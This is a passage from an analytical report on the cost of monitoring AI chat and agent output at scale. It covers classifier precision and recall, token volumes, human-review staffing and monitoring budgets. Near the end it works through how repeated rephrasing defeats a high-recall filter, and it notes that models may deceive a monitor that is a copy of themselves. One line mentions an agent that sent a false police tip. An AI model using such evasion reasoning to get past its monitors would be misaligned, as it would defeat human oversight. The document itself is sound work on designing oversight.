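Better precision is the least painful way to send fewer items to reviewers, but it has a limit. In the example's first year, 90 of the 1,000 daily flags are correct, so precision is 9%. Even if the software made no false alarms, correct flags would pass 1,000 a day after about 19 months, and ten reviewers could no longer look at every real case.

A second automatic check can remove many false alarms. The second stage of Claude Code's auto mode cut wrongful blocks about 21-fold, which would offset two years of growth at 4.6-fold a year. It also let through about a tenth of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. A third stage would probably achieve less, because the false alarms that remain after two checks are the hardest to tell from real cases.

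Grouping items can help more, because a reviewer can make one decision about an account, a stream or an agent's whole session that covers thousands of items. This works well when growth comes from existing users doing more, but helps much less when it comes from new users, since each needs a separate decision.

The operator can also let the software decide and have people check a random sample of its decisions. A sample of 1,000 flags is enough to estimate precision to within about three percentage points, whether the software raised ten thousand flags or ten million, so this part of the human workload need not grow. Appeals still grow with volume, unless the company stops reviewing them. Recall is much harder to estimate this way. If one unflagged exchange in 10 million is harmful, as in the example, reviewers would have to read 100 million of them to find about ten. Testing recall with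 planted attacks takes less work.

### Capacity and published volumes

The 4.6-fold rate comes from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Jason Li of Epoch AI. It estimates the growth in AI chips' capacity to run agents, which grew much faster than raw computing capacity (2.6-fold). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates the estimate to 18 November 2026. Li explains the index behind it in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index also accounts for communication between chips and for memory, which long agent sessions depend on heavily.

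AI output can grow more slowly than chip capacity, because chips may sit in a warehouse waiting for a data centre to be finished, train new models, or run larger models that write fewer tokens. Output can also grow faster than capacity if better software lets the same chips write more.

Published volumes nevertheless suggest growth at least as fast. Google's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later (Rijo 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That increase is also about 4.6-fold, by coincidence. OpenAI's API reached 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, 20 times as many as two years before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. That averages about 4.5-fold growth a year.

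Google's monthly token total across its products grew faster, from 480 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion over the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that token volumes have recently grown about tenfold a year.

With a fixed staff, the share of output flagged would have to fall 18-fold over three years if volume grew 2.6-fold a year, and 1,000-fold if it grew tenfold a year. Growth can be even faster inside AI companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. That can't continue for long, since it would mean growth of about 4,000-fold in a year. But three months of such growth would leave a fixed team of reviewers with eight times as many alerts, unless the monitor flagged a smaller share.

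### How many people it would take to read everything

A person who reads four words a second gets through about 5.3 tokens a second. The number of people who must be reading at any moment is therefore:

readers = tokens per second × 0.75 ÷ 4

Covering each post day and night takes 4.2 full-time employees, as in the estimates for Chinese platforms. The table applies this ratio to the Google and OpenAI volumes above and to three other figures. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers and a total of 60 trillion tokens a month for Meta's 85,000 employees. OpenAI's heaviest internal user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026).

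| Whose tokens | Volume | Readers at any moment | Full-time employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All providers | 40 quadrillion a quarter | 950 million | 4 billion |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 230 million | 960 million |
| Google's API, third quarter of 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 100 million | 420 million |
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 19 million | 79 million |
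| Meta's employees | 60 trillion a month | 4.3 million | 18 million |
| OpenAI's heaviest internal user | 100 billion a month | 7,100 | 30,000 |

Google would need nearly as many full-time readers as its Gemini app has monthly users to read everything its API processes. A team of 15,000 people, the size of Facebook's moderation team in 2019, could read about 11.5 billion tokens in a 40-hour week, and Google's API processes that many in 22 seconds.

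These figures overstate the amount of checking needed, because they probably count what the models read as well as what they write. If Google's models read eight tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumes for general use, reading only the output would take about 100 million employees. Agents inflate the totals further by rereading their own history at every step. In the 200-step session from the previous section, new text makes up only 1% of the tokens the agent's model processes. As agents do more of the work, token volumes may therefore grow much faster than the amount of text that needs checking.

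None of these corrections makes it practical for people to read everything, so they can read only what software selects. At $15 an hour, a person costs about $780 per million tokens read, compared with $3 for the large monitor in the earlier estimates and $0.20 for the small filter.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents if we count agents rather than tokens. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the computing hardware made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. At China's ratio of one moderator per 50 channels, 100 million agents running around the clock would require 2 million people on duty at any time and 8.4 million employees in total.

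### What 1%, 5% and 25% buy

A percentage of the computing bill buys very different amounts of checking, depending on what the guarded model costs. The table uses three examples:

- A chat on an expensive model, with Anthropic's published costs as a guide.
- A chat on a cheap model that costs 0.06 cents per exchange, with a filter that also costs 0.06 cents. Those are the costs of a 2,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer if the model charges $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, and the filter charges $0.20 per million.
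- The 200-step agent session from the previous section, which cost $7.29.

| Use | 1% overhead | 5% overhead | 25% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat on an expensive model | A probe and a second check for one narrow subject | The same for about four subjects | A separate classifier on every prompt and answer |
| Chat on a cheap model | The filter on 1 exchange in 100 | The filter on 1 in 20 | The filter on 1 in 4 |
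| Long agent session | A full review of about one session in nine | A full review of nearly six in ten | A check before each risky action and a full review of every session |

For expensive chat models, raising the monitoring budget from 1% to 5% probably helps the most. Anthropic's first design would fit within the 25% budget, but its later design does a similar job for about 1%. A developer with a 5% budget could extend the later design to cyberattacks and a few other subjects. The exchange classifier that Anthropic tried between the two would add about 36% if it ran on everything, which exceeds even the largest budget.

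Monitoring is hardest to afford when the model being monitored is cheap. If checking an exchange costs as much as generating it, a monitoring budget of 1% of the generation cost leaves 99% of exchanges unchecked, and a budget of 25% leaves 75% unchecked. A smaller filter that costs 80% less could check every exchange for 20%, but a 1% budget would still cover only one exchange in 20. A developer that can use an activation probe avoids this problem, but a business that buys only the model's text can't use one.

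For agents, a budget set as a percentage is hardest to meet in short sessions. A single review costs 26% of a 50-step session, slightly more than the largest budget in the table allows. A 200-step session allows much more monitoring. Checking each risky action costs $0.84 and reviewing the whole record at the end costs $0.63, which together add 20% to the session's cost.

An operator can monitor some sessions more heavily than others. Suppose one session in 20 gives the agent wide permissions, such as deleting databases, making payments or publishing files. If the operator spends 20% extra compute on monitoring those sessions and nothing on the rest, its average overhead is 1%. This is probably the best use of a small budget, provided that the operator knows in advance which sessions are dangerous. That can be hard to know. Filling in web forms had not looked like a dangerous permission before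 the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

A real bill gives a sense of the sums. Peter Steinberger, the developer of the open-source agent project OpenClaw, posted a 30-day total of $1.3 million for 603 billion tokens, which about 100 coding agents had used for a team of three people. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* counts 7.6 million requests, so the average request processed about 79,000 tokens. Suppose 3,000 of those were new text that a monitor had not read before:

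- With 1%, or $13,000, a small filter could read all the new text for about $4,600. The rest would pay for a large monitor to read about an eighth of it.
- With 5%, or $65,000, the large monitor could read about 95% of it once.
- With 25%, or $326,000, the large monitor could read everything once for $68,000. The remaining $258,000 would pay for about 2,600 hours of human review at $100 an hour.

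These calculations leave out the monitor's own written reasoning. Even without it, 2,600 hours is a month's work for about 16 people, to watch three people's agents. A quarter of the bill is a generous budget for this team, and most of it would be better spent on repeated automatic checks while the agents work.

### What companies have paid and what they could pay

Anthropic calculated its two overhead figures from prices and tests, not actual spending, but they show what the company considered acceptable. It worked to eliminate a 23.7% overhead and presents 1% as practical. OpenAI probably spends a much higher percentage on monitoring its internal coding agents, but it does so only on its own traffic, where it doesn't risk losing customers. The safety budgets of Facebook and TikTok, at 4% to 10% of revenue, cover so much besides moderation that they set only a loose upper limit on what moderation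 cost.

Anthropic's computing and related infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Spending 1% of that on monitoring would come to about $100 million a quarter, 5% to $500 million and 25% to $2.5 billion. The total includes training and research, so the same percentages of the cost of serving users would be smaller. But $500 million a quarter would pay 40,000 people $50,000 a year each, and that is as many people as TikTok once had in trust and safety.

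Another way to judge affordability is to ask how long capacity takes to grow by the amount that the checks consume:

years of growth used up = ln(1 + overhead) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Growth of 4.6-fold a year makes up for a 1% overhead in about two days, a 5% overhead in 12 days and a 25% overhead in 53 days. A company that added a quarter to its serving costs to pay for monitoring would therefore serve about as much text as it could have served less than two months earlier without monitoring. By this measure, the industry as a whole can afford even the largest of the three budgets.

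Monitoring overhead looks different to a single company whose rivals don't pay for it. With a fixed stock of chips, a 25% overhead means serving 20% fewer customers or charging more. In May, Epoch AI estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, and expected demand to grow faster and push up the price of large models. When chips are short, every processor that runs a monitor could have served a paying customer instead. Customers are also watching their bills. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that cost has become a "huge issue". A rival that skipped a 25% overhead could charge a fifth less than the company that monitors and make the same profit.

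Competition can also favour more checking, when customers want it. Auto mode, for example, lets people leave an agent to work alone, and many of them would presumably accept a 12% overhead to avoid approving hundreds of commands. But customers have little reason to pay for checks against weapons or scheming, which mainly protect other people.

Expected harm can put a figure on this. A check is worth its cost if:

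chance of harm × share of harm prevented × loss > cost of the check

The full package of checks costs $1.47 a session. If it prevents 80% of the harm, then for an agent confined to a test folder, where the worst mistake costs $100, the package pays for itself only if such a mistake happens in more than one session in 54. For an agent that could destroy $100,000 worth of data, the threshold is one session in 54,000. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of that loss, the package saves it money only above one session in 5,400. Between those last two rates, the developer will rationally leave out checks that would benefit everyone.

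Regulation can close that gap by making all competitors pay for monitoring, or by imposing penalties large enough to make developers bear more of the loss. Kuaishou's fine was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, so a company that expected one such fine a year would save money by paying it instead of spending 1% of revenue on prevention.

Compliance with a rule that required a fixed monitoring overhead would be easy to check, but the rule would have the same weakness as China's staffing ratio. A developer could comply by running a compute-heavy classifier that caught very little, while one that could monitor effectively with 1% overhead would have to waste the rest. Requirements for coverage, detection delay and recall on planted attacks would be harder to enforce, but they would reward more efficient checks and let the overhead vary with what an agent can do.

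### Where live video is a poor guide

An AI developer has an easier job than a video platform in several respects. One is that a developer can stop an agent's actions by pausing it, while a platform can only cut the broadcast. If Facebook had cut the Christchurch broadcast in its first minute, it would have spared the viewers, but the attack would have continued.

Pausing an AI agent is also less disruptive than pausing live video. An agent that is editing code can wait ten minutes for a reviewer and then continue from the same point, whereas a football match goes on while its stream is paused. The advantage disappears when the agent deals with the outside world in real time, as on a phone call.

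A probe takes little compute because the developer can read the model's internal signals. TikTok has to compute everything it knows about a stream from the pictures and sound, and it has no access to the broadcaster's intentions.

A false alarm can also do less damage with AI output than with live video, because a developer can run the task again but a platform can't restage an interrupted broadcast. If a filter wrongly stopped 1.9% of answers and the service rewrote each one from the beginning, the cost would rise by at most about 1.9%, as long as the second attempt passed. Developers can also use reruns for testing, whereas Facebook had no way to produce hundreds of realistic versions of a shooting. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs of a certain task, 300 runs in a closed test environment have a 95% chance of showing the misbehavior at least once.

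The comparison also makes AI monitoring look easier than it is in some ways. Chats lack the bystanders of a public broadcast, and nobody reads most of the work that many agents do. Steinberger's team of three had about 33 agents per person, not far from China's 50 channels per moderator. But those agents together made nearly three requests a second, day and night, or about one per second for each person, so nobody on the team could have followed them as an audience follows a broadcast.

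Users can also retry. A gunman has one attack to broadcast, but someone who wants forbidden instructions can rephrase the question all evening. If a classifier catches each attempt with a probability of r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

chance of success = 1 − rⁿ

With 99% recall and 100 attempts, that is 63%. High recall on single exchanges is therefore weak protection against persistence.

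The remedy is to count flags per user. If the service closes an account at the fifth flag, the same person has only about a 5% chance of success before losing the account. An ordinary user whose requests set off a false alarm 0.05% of the time would rarely reach five flags in 1,000 requests, though a virologist doing legitimate work might reach five in a week. The Kuaishou attack is a reminder that people who lose one account can open another. The rule also fails if many users reach the model through one business's account. If people download a model's weights and run it themselves, the developer can't see their attempts.

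Unlike streamers, copies of a model also share the same weights and therefore the same faults, so one successful jailbreak may work for everyone who learns of it. But one round of retraining can fix the fault in every copy the developer runs, whereas banning one streamer doesn't change how the next one behaves.

Live video moderation doesn't show how to monitor a model that tries to deceive its monitor, especially when the monitor is a copy of the same model. Streamers do try to fool moderators, but streamers and moderators are different people with no shared training.

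The largest difference between monitoring live video and monitoring agents is that a late check can still limit the harm from a broadcast, but may do nothing about an agent's payment, leak or deletion. If 100 million agents each took 1,000 actions a day, and one action in a million would do irreversible damage, there would be 100,000 such actions a day. Checking every action beforehand but missing 17% of the damaging ones would let 17,000 through. A review the next morning could not reverse the damage, however much compute it used.
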